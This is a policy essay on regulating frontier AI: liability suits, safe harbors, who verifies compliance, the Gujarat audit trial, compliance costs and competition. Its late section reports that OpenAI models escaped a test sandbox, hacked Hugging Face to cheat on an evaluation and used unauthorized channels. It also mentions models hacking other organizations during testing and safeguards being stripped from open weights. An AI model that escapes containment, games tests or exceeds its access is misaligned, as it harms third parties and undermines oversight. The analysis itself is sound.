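Causation is even harder to establish for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a malicious user with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computation. The original developer usually can't monitor how people use its model. It may have released a safe version that was made dangerous by someone anonymous or penniless. Few companies will want to release powerful open models if the law holds the original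 developer liable for every modified copy, but victims may have nobody to sue if only the modifier is liable. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change with later models.

Lawsuits are also slow. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the case settled in January 2026. A frontier developer could have trained at least one new model in those 15 months. Suing before a catastrophe is also hard. Claimants in federal court must usually show that a specific injury is imminent, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about whether anyone could bring such a suit.

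Money can largely compensate someone for the loss of a house, but it can't restore a life, and after a large enough disaster there may be no working courts to award it.

### US court cases by December 2026

American courts have so far dealt mostly with chatbots that allegedly harmed their own users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 lawsuits against OpenAI by September, including some about harm to people around the user. A California judge had ordered a group of them to be coordinated in February (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The claimants in the 12 coordinated cases say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

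An early question was whether a chatbot is a product. Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that strict product liability did not apply to software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida held that the app was a product to the extent that the alleged defect came from its design rather than the ideas or expressions in it, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The court dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let the wrongful death claim continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

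The line between design and ideas could matter a great deal in a case about biological weapons. A missing filter looks like a design defect, but a developer would say the instructions its model gave were ideas. Other courts may also draw the line elsewhere. A California state court held that social media platforms were not products, though it let negligence claims against them proceed. In a case about a user's suicide, Google argued similarly in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs don't suit product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

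Developers have had less success with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected it as a defense for chatbots. In July 2026, a Delaware judge also let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim against Google over false statements by its chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026).

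The cases most relevant to catastrophic misuse involve users who attacked other people. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months earlier, OpenAI had considered warning the police about her violent conversations with ChatGPT but only closed her account, and she opened another. Survivors and families suing OpenAI say it gave her "substantial assistance" and should have alerted the police. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On December 5, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the release of her conversations, which may show how much warning OpenAI had.

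OpenAI faces a similar case over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument broadly, victims of an AI-assisted attack could lose before a jury considered whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has also had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

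States can avoid some of these difficulties by suing over what a company told the public, which may not require proof that the model caused a particular death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October 2026 accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The suits also cite the danger of AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa's includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

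The rulings described here only allowed certain claims to continue, and none found a developer liable. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI settled Garcia's case and several others without admitting liability or disclosing the terms. A settlement may be the best result for a family, but it sets no precedent, and when the terms are secret, other developers learn little about how much they might have to pay for carelessness.

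### Safe harbors

Some proposals would create a safe harbor, which protects developers from lawsuits if they meet an agreed safety standard. Under Ball's version, the government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return victims could not sue it in tort over its customers' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. The protection might not cover harm that a model caused without anyone misusing it.

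Developers will join a safe harbor only if the protection is worth at least as much to them as meeting the requirements costs. The company in the earlier example expects a bill of $50 million, so it would spend at most about that much, plus whatever it would save by avoiding legal fees and bad publicity. If the certifier required a $200 million safeguard, the company would probably decline to join, even if the safeguard would save the public more than it cost. Stricter liability would make the protection more valuable, so a government that wanted a demanding safe harbor might first have to make developers easier to sue.

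This bargain is worse for victims if the certifier sets a poor standard, because they can no longer ask a court whether the developer was careful enough. Legislators could instead treat certification as evidence of reasonable care that a claimant may try to rebut. Developers would get less protection and would presumably accept fewer demands in exchange, but a jury could still hold a certified company liable for ignoring a danger its own tests had revealed.

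## Who checks compliance: companies, private verifiers or government

How strict a requirement is in practice depends on how well compliance is checked. Suppose a law requires a safeguard that costs $20 million and sets a $100 million fine for leaving it out. If officials catch one offender in ten, a developer that skips the safeguard can expect to pay $10 million on average, which is less than the safeguard costs. If they catch one in four, the expected fine rises to $25 million, and complying becomes cheaper under the same law.

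Every form of requirement depends on how compliance is checked. Employees can switch off a prescribed filter after an inspection. An outcome standard depends on who runs the test, and a requirement to write a plan depends on whether anyone competent reads it. In a negligence case, the jury may have little evidence beyond the developer's own records.

### One weak filter under four arrangements

Suppose a developer's framework promises a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests, and the filter really blocks 90%.

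Under self-reporting, the developer runs the test and decides what to publish. If it publishes the 90% figure, anyone can compare that with the promise, but if it writes only that it tested the filter and found it adequate, officials have no particular reason to ask for more. California's SB 53 penalizes misleading statements, but someone, probably an employee, first has to discover that a statement is misleading. Self-reporting is cheap, and it does bring some bad news to light. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) points to a series of disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organizations during testing.

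A developer can also hire an auditor of its choice, under a contract that sets which records and systems the auditor may examine. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares this to a professor glancing at an essay to see that the student answered the question. An auditor who reran the filter test would notice the gap between 99% and 90%, but could not object if the developer had promised only "a filter" in its framework. If the auditor refuses to certify the developer, the developer can look for a more accommodating firm. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the White House wants developers to hire auditors by the end of December 2026.

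An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The developer chooses and pays the IVO, but must give it access to its operations and records. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, the IVO would send its findings to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not hide the 90% figure. Officials might still have been unable to do much about it, because that version let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only when a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO approach, praised the bill but asked Congress to let the government press companies to fix weaknesses earlier.

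Finally, government evaluators can test the model. They don't depend on the developer for income, and they may have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But they can examine only what the law lets them see or the developer chooses to show them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework covers hacking, so its tests would miss the weak biology filter. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes the program for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, which means no outsider can catch a mistake.

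| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who pays | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Staff see everything. Outsiders see what the developer publishes. | Developer | The developer, or a state attorney general if a statement is misleading |
| Audit bought by the developer | The auditor sees what the contract allows. The developer sees the report. | Developer | The auditor can withhold its certificate, and the developer can change auditors |
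| Licensed IVO | The IVO sees operations and records. The government sees the findings. | Developer | The government, as far as the statute allows. It can also revoke the IVO's license |
| Government testing | Officials see what the law requires or the developer offers. Results may be secret. | Taxpayers | Officials, if a statute lets them restrict the model |

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the idea behind IVOs. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They thought that governments lacked the technical knowledge to write detailed requirements for AI, and that industry standards bodies had the knowledge but had not been elected to decide how much risk the public should bear. They proposed that the government set the goal and private regulators compete to find the best way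 of reaching it.

In one of their examples, self-driving cars, the government sets a maximum accident rate. Firms that want to regulate carmakers apply for a license and show that their methods can keep cars below that rate. Every carmaker must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. One regulator might write ordinary rules and inspect for compliance, while another might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot risky driving. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, because each must meet the government's target to keep its license. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients and can suspend or revoke the regulator's license if there are too many.

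In effect, this is an outcome standard for the regulator. Hadfield and Clark hope that profit will draw money and talent into building tools for regulating AI, as it already has into building AI. They don't think a government agency would invent such tools, even if it could hire the engineers.

The car example works because crashes are frequent enough to count. No AI-assisted epidemic has occurred, so an excellent regulator and a careless one would both have a perfect record. The government would have to judge their methods instead, which requires the expertise it was hoping to get from them.

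Frontier AI may also have too few companies for such a market. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a given type of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If three verifiers shared seven of them, each would have two or three clients, and losing one could cost a verifier a third or half of its income. Hadfield and Clark also expect the government's job to get easier, since it might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but that advantage disappears when there are only five or ten companies.

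Ball's proposed safe harbor, which would protect certified developers from some lawsuits, adapts the idea to frontier AI. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would publish its own technical standards and audit its clients once a year. Ball wanted the commission to have no broad power to write rules, so that it could not gradually become a conventional regulator.

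Ball's safeguard against lenient verifiers is a collective penalty. If the commission finds that a verifier was negligent and revokes its license, every developer the verifier had certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore want to avoid a verifier with a reputation for leniency. Ball concedes that the penalty is blunt. He intends it to discourage the commission from revoking licenses except for serious misconduct, but it might make the commission too reluctant even then. If one verifier had certified half the industry, revoking its license would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and they would lobby hard against it.

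### How to pay a verifier

*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2023) models what happens when the government adds its own payments to verifiers. It compares a "bounty," which pays a verifier only when it catches unsafe behavior, with a "vigilant" incentive, which pays the verifier unless it fails to detect unsafe behavior. In the model, the bounty destabilized the market, while vigilant incentives sustained it.

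A simple example, not theirs, shows one reason. Suppose the payment is $10 million per developer, thorough testing costs $3 million, and a thorough verifier catches 80% of unsafe developers. The table shows the verifier's expected payment.

| Scheme | Half of developers unsafe | 2% of developers unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $4 million | $160,000 |
| Vigilant | $9 million | $9.96 million |

While many developers are unsafe, the bounty covers the cost of testing. But good testing deters unsafe behavior, so the verifier ends up with almost nobody to catch and can no longer afford to test. Developers can then become careless again. A verifier on the vigilant scheme still gets paid when its clients behave well.

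The vigilant scheme also has a weakness. With 2% of developers unsafe, a verifier that did no testing would still expect $9.8 million. Skipping the tests would save it $3 million and lower its expected payment by only $160,000. The threat of losing its license could correct this. If the license were worth $500 million in future business, thorough testing would avoid an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 million, or $8 million. But the threat only works if the government finds out when a verifier has missed something. *Both eyes open* concludes that a regulatory market needs a vigilant government regulator.

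### Verifiers paid by the companies they judge

A developer that can choose its verifier can choose a lenient one. No bribery is needed, because verifiers know that a reputation for failing the developers they check will lose them business, and a doubtful test result can usually be read more than one way. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers also have reason to avoid a strict verifier, even if it is fast and competent.

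Credit-rating agencies are the usual warning about verifiers paid by those they check. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest the fees affected ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

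Hadfield and Clark put more of the blame on the government. Rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors, and nobody formally oversaw them. Hadfield and Clark's other example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed years of underfunded oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. On this view, private checking can work if the government oversees the checkers.

### The Gujarat experiment

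The best evidence on whether better incentives make auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution on three visits a year. Auditors had to be technically qualified and recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, less than proper measurements cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

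Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They put a random half of the plants under a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
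- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the rechecks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit on airborne particles, but 59% of the rechecks exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

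| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better firms.

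The result is evidence against relying on licensing alone, since Gujarat's auditors already had licenses they could lose. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the trial doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks. They did find some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The regulator also had a record of punishing polluters, and honest reports might have changed nothing if it had lacked the power to do so. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the sample.

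An audit of a frontier AI model is harder to recheck than a reading of a smokestack's emissions. A second team could rerun a fifth of a verifier's tests on the same model, which would expose invented or careless results. Rerunning tests could not settle whether a framework is adequate, because honest experts might disagree about that. On that question, an IVO would be more like a rating agency, whose opinions about rare future events may not be proved wrong for years. An IVO with two or three clients would also depend on each of them far more than a Gujarat auditor did, since a single audit team there could take on 15 plants.

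Several proposals would make verifiers less dependent on the developers they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. The fee system is opt-in, however, so developers with the most to hide would have little reason to join. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have developers pay into a common fund. Pooling the money helps less if developers still choose who assesses them, because a strict assessor could lose work.

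Ball would keep verifiers independent partly through rules about their staff. Staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, and the law could limit how many of them had recently worked in the industry. He acknowledges that much of the expertise is in those companies, so a strict limit could leave a verifier independent but unable to understand what it was checking.

### The federal testing center

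The US government's evaluators work at CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gets. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small for its duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. On either budget figure, the center spends far less in a year than a leading developer spends on one frontier system.

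King notes that the center also has no legal authority to regulate. It had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of them from its website without explanation. In April, the White House had removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now acting director.

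In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The center still publishes some work on methods. On November 24 it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guidance may help other evaluators, but it doesn't include the results of officials' tests of particular models.

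A government evaluator can be independent of developers but still face political pressure. ABC News reported in November that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear the White House will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

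In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year. Even a government that relied on private verifiers would need some of this capacity. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), favors more federal support for independent auditors but also argues that the government should be able to run evaluations itself as a backstop.

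### Outside evaluators

No one can reliably count the qualified private evaluators, partly because the field has no common accreditation. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, the IVO model's main advocate, calls the field growing but young and not yet adequate to the need. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that the market "has not yet materialized at scale", because industry demand is weak and investors hesitate to fund firms without customers. A legal duty to hire a verifier would create customers, but not immediately the experts to serve them. If the deadline arrived before the experts did, it would favor firms willing to sign off on work they barely understood.

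Taylor, who set up the federal center and now runs an AI company, worries that AI capabilities are growing faster than the ability to check them. He proposes public, standardized testing tools. Shared tools would let a small verifier do more and make results easier to compare. But developers can train on a public test, so verifiers would still need some tests they had kept private.

Evaluators also need access to the models. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the company or vendors it selects. An evaluator that no developer has hired may be limited to the public version, without access to internal records or a version with the safeguards turned off. NTIA suggests the government could help independent auditors get access to AI systems.

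## Arguments for lighter and for stricter requirements

A legislature that has chosen a form of regulation still has to decide how strict to make it. Opponents of strict requirements worry mostly about cost, conflicting state laws and competition with China. Supporters worry that companies would not pay for the worst harms and that competition makes them rush. Most of these arguments hold for some requirements but not others, and people often use evidence about one kind of law to attack or defend another.

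### What compliance costs

Companies of any size have to pay someone to read a new statute, so the same requirement takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the usual remedy, a threshold that exempts some companies from burdensome duties. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither state aimed its law at small developers. Even when California legislators were considering a threshold of $100 million, only xAI and OpenAI, which investors had valued at $300 billion, were publicly known to meet it, according to *SB 53 FAQs*.

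In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, gathers several cost estimates, including some for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. Officials expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called that estimate far too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company.

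Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to estimate how many hours of work New York's RAISE Act would create. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The estimates are for the June 2025 bill, which required regular outside audits and was stricter than the final law.

The table calculates the cost of the hours at $100.61 each, the lawyers' wage in an official California study. It compares that cost with the lowest revenue at which the heavier state duties apply to a developer.

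| Requirement | Cost per company | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule, official estimate | $34,000 a year | 0.007% |
| The same rule, payments executive's estimate | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | 0.11% to 0.16% |
| June 2025 version of the RAISE Act | $108,000 to $283,000 in the first year | 0.02% to 0.06% |

All of these figures are uncertain. Rinehart suspects that official estimates are generally too low, though government auditors have found large errors in both directions. Even if the highest RAISE estimate were ten times too low, the cost would be only about 0.6% of revenue.

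However, a strict requirement can cost far more than its paperwork. If a developer expects a model to bring in $500 million a year, a one-month delay costs it about $42 million, roughly 150 times the highest paperwork estimate for the RAISE Act. The estimates in the table are therefore good evidence that large developers can afford to publish safety frameworks, but they are almost no help in estimating the cost of licensing or other requirements that could delay a release.

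The concern about small firms is much more convincing for laws on the use of AI. California's rules on privacy risk assessments and automated decisions could apply to up to 52,326 businesses. The official study estimated the first-year cost of the two sets of rules at $28,600 to $39,600 per business, or 1.4% to 2% of revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million a year. A separate California bill, AB 1018, defined automated decision systems so broadly that the state's water board warned it might cover Excel workbooks. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) used language models to estimate that the bill could cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years.

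European estimates of compliance costs are hard to apply to frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. For a $100 million training run, the first would mean up to $17 million and the second less than $500,000. The 17% figure dates from 2021, three years before the EU enacted the law.

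### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is a useful test of whether technology regulation hurts small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the arrival of new ones. In its model of the market, consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

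Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, point out that the study had no comparison group and overlooked Google's first large removal of outdated apps, which happened at about the same time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which served the same European users, had no similar drop and kept shrinking at about the same slow pace as it had since 2016. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but given their criticisms, one third is not a reliable estimate of how many.

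Studies of investment are more persuasive because they compare Europe with other places. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that after the law took effect, European start-ups closed fewer deals and raised less money than those in the United States and elsewhere. The declines were largest for newer firms, consumer businesses and firms that relied on data. A later study of nearly 100,000 deals found a 13% fall in US venture investment in the EU, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. European founders depend heavily on US venture money. The National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that US venture funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones since 2013.

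These findings apply fairly well to state laws on automated decisions, which, like the GDPR, can reach ordinary businesses that handle personal data. They are less relevant to a law with a $500 million revenue threshold, because a company that large can afford a compliance department, though investors might still worry that a start-up will one day cross the threshold or that legislators will lower it. The studies also measure the GDPR's drawbacks but not its benefits. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* observes that the GDPR made apps less intrusive, which was its purpose.

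### Many state laws or one national law

Nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026 considered AI bills, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), an announcement from a technology trade association. The association objects that companies face different definitions and duties in each state, which raises costs and creates legal uncertainty. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, despite the president's warning not to.

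Very few of these bills concern frontier models. CSIS counts hundreds of state AI bills over the past few years, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills for that year alone. CSIS's comparison of frontier laws covers just six state bills, three of which have become law, in California, New York and Illinois.

Those three laws are similar enough that one compliance program could cover most of what they require. They share a compute threshold and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California and Illinois usually allow 15 days, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. A developer that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor would meet all three states' requirements on these points. The seller of a hiring tool has a stronger complaint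 about differing state laws, because it has to follow dozens of states without a large legal department.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a broader version of the argument. They contend that bills like California's and New York's impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh the local benefits. They want Congress to govern the national AI market and states to punish harmful uses within their borders. This is a reason to prefer federal law, but it does not show how strict that law should be, since a strict national law would be as uniform as a light one. CSIS adds that the states have been useful test beds, since they have tried several approaches while Congress has passed none.

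### Competition with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that with a moratorium on AI development, "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The worry deserves attention because a rival that does not follow American rules could take the lead, and American safety requirements would then apply to the second-best models. But most requirements would slow developers far less than a moratorium would.

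How a requirement affects the American lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows development. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. A 30-day government review of each finished model would cut the effective lead to about five months. Further reviews would not shrink it more, because developers can train the next model while they wait. A requirement that slowed American development by 10% would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. This assumes that Chinese developers keep their current pace. If they advance partly by copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

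Some strict requirements would protect the US lead over China in AI. A spy who stole a model's weights could quickly erase that lead, so people who worry most about China have a strong reason to support mandatory security for weights. The administration's AI Action Plan, which opens by criticizing "red tape", also calls for preventing the theft of advanced AI. In June 2026 the government went further and barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Few of the safety bills in Congress would disrupt a company's sales as abruptly.

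### Rules that protect large companies

Strict requirements can help companies that already dominate an industry. If a license costs $20 million to obtain, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of that revenue on it, while a challenger with $100 million spends 20%. People have been suspicious about this since 2023, when OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models. An established developer could sincerely believe in licensing and also profit from it.

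Large developers' later actions do not fit this theory very well. If they had wanted heavy rules to keep out rivals, they might have welcomed compulsory audits, which they could afford more easily. CSIS reports that industry instead opposed such audits in New York and California, and that legislators removed them from both bills. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of audits among the changes lawmakers made to SB 53 to satisfy opponents.

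Companies may also have captured the process by keeping requirements close to what they already do. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It also notes that much the same group of companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, has commented on all the main American and European frameworks. Anthropic's proposal for legislators was the only one of the nine frameworks in the comparison without measures to secure model weights. This influence has an innocent explanation, because these companies know the most about frontier models, but it has made the laws lighter.

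Small firms have had less say. In September 2026, Representatives Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, announced a caucus to involve small AI businesses in writing a federal framework, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot recall them or see what people do with them, so a duty to control every copy amounts to a ban on publishing. California's SB 1047 came close to this, because it would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives. CSIS calls this one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit it. The idea has returned in Congress, where Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want powerful frontier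 models to have a "kill switch". A duty to publish a safety framework, by contrast, is no harder for an open developer to meet than for a closed one.

Open-weight models let researchers study a model's internals without the developer's permission, and they let small firms build products without paying a large competitor for access. But the case against exempting open models from strict requirements has grown stronger as the models have improved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities that OpenAI's own models showed in July 2026. OpenAI is not neutral, because it competes with those developers, but if the prediction is right, a law that binds only closed developers would leave the same abilities available to anyone with enough computing power. Legislators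 would have to restrict the release of the most dangerous open models or accept their spread and spend more on defense. They could do either without restricting the many open models that are far from dangerous.

### Regulating before the risks are clear

In 2023, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors limited regulation, argued for waiting to regulate in *Rules for Robots*. He borrowed the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency to describe rules that governments adopt before they understand a problem. He objected that proposals for AI licensing and a federal AI agency lacked evidence of the danger or of the remedy's effectiveness. He also argued that companies often have strong incentives to fix problems that threaten their money or reputation, and that they can act faster than a regulator. He accepted regulation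 where existing law was inadequate and markets had substantially failed.

Rinehart adds that lawmakers may be regulating the wrong thing. Someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon needs materials as well as instructions, and Rinehart considers access to those materials the real risk. This is a good argument for controlling the materials, but it does not apply to cyberattacks, which may require only a computer and an internet connection.

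Uncertainty about AI's dangers is a better argument against requiring detailed safeguards than against requiring disclosure. Officials who don't know which dangers are real can still require developers to test for them and publish the results, and an unnecessary disclosure duty does little damage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Views differ within AEI, a free-market think tank, since Rinehart also works there and objected to New York's bill.

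### The events of 2026

In 2023, Broughel could describe the loss of control over AI as hypothetical. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. It said the models communicated through unauthorized channels and took actions "that no human directed", and called the episode a "warning shot".

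Some outside experts thought the early headlines were exaggerated. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system had not gone rogue but had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. This fits OpenAI's finding that the system's search for test answers was a main cause. His explanation is only slightly reassuring, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whatever the reason. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of a model during a test. It is not direct evidence about biological weapons, and the damage OpenAI described falls far short of a catastrophe as US laws define it.

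The incident also exposed a gap in many proposals. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. A requirement that applies only at release, such as a license to put a model on the market, would not have covered it. In August, Subramanyam responded by seeking to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

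Three months before the incident, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. CSIS reports that this led the Trump administration to consider government review of models before release for the first time, although its June order made participation voluntary. Mythos supports the case for stricter rules by showing that dangerous capabilities have arrived, and the case for lighter ones by showing that a developer may hold back a model when no law requires it.

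### Competition and caution

Companies take too little care when other people would bear most of the losses from a disaster, as the earlier bankruptcy calculations showed. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim was another business that had no say in OpenAI's test. Competition may also make caution expensive, even for executives who want to be careful.

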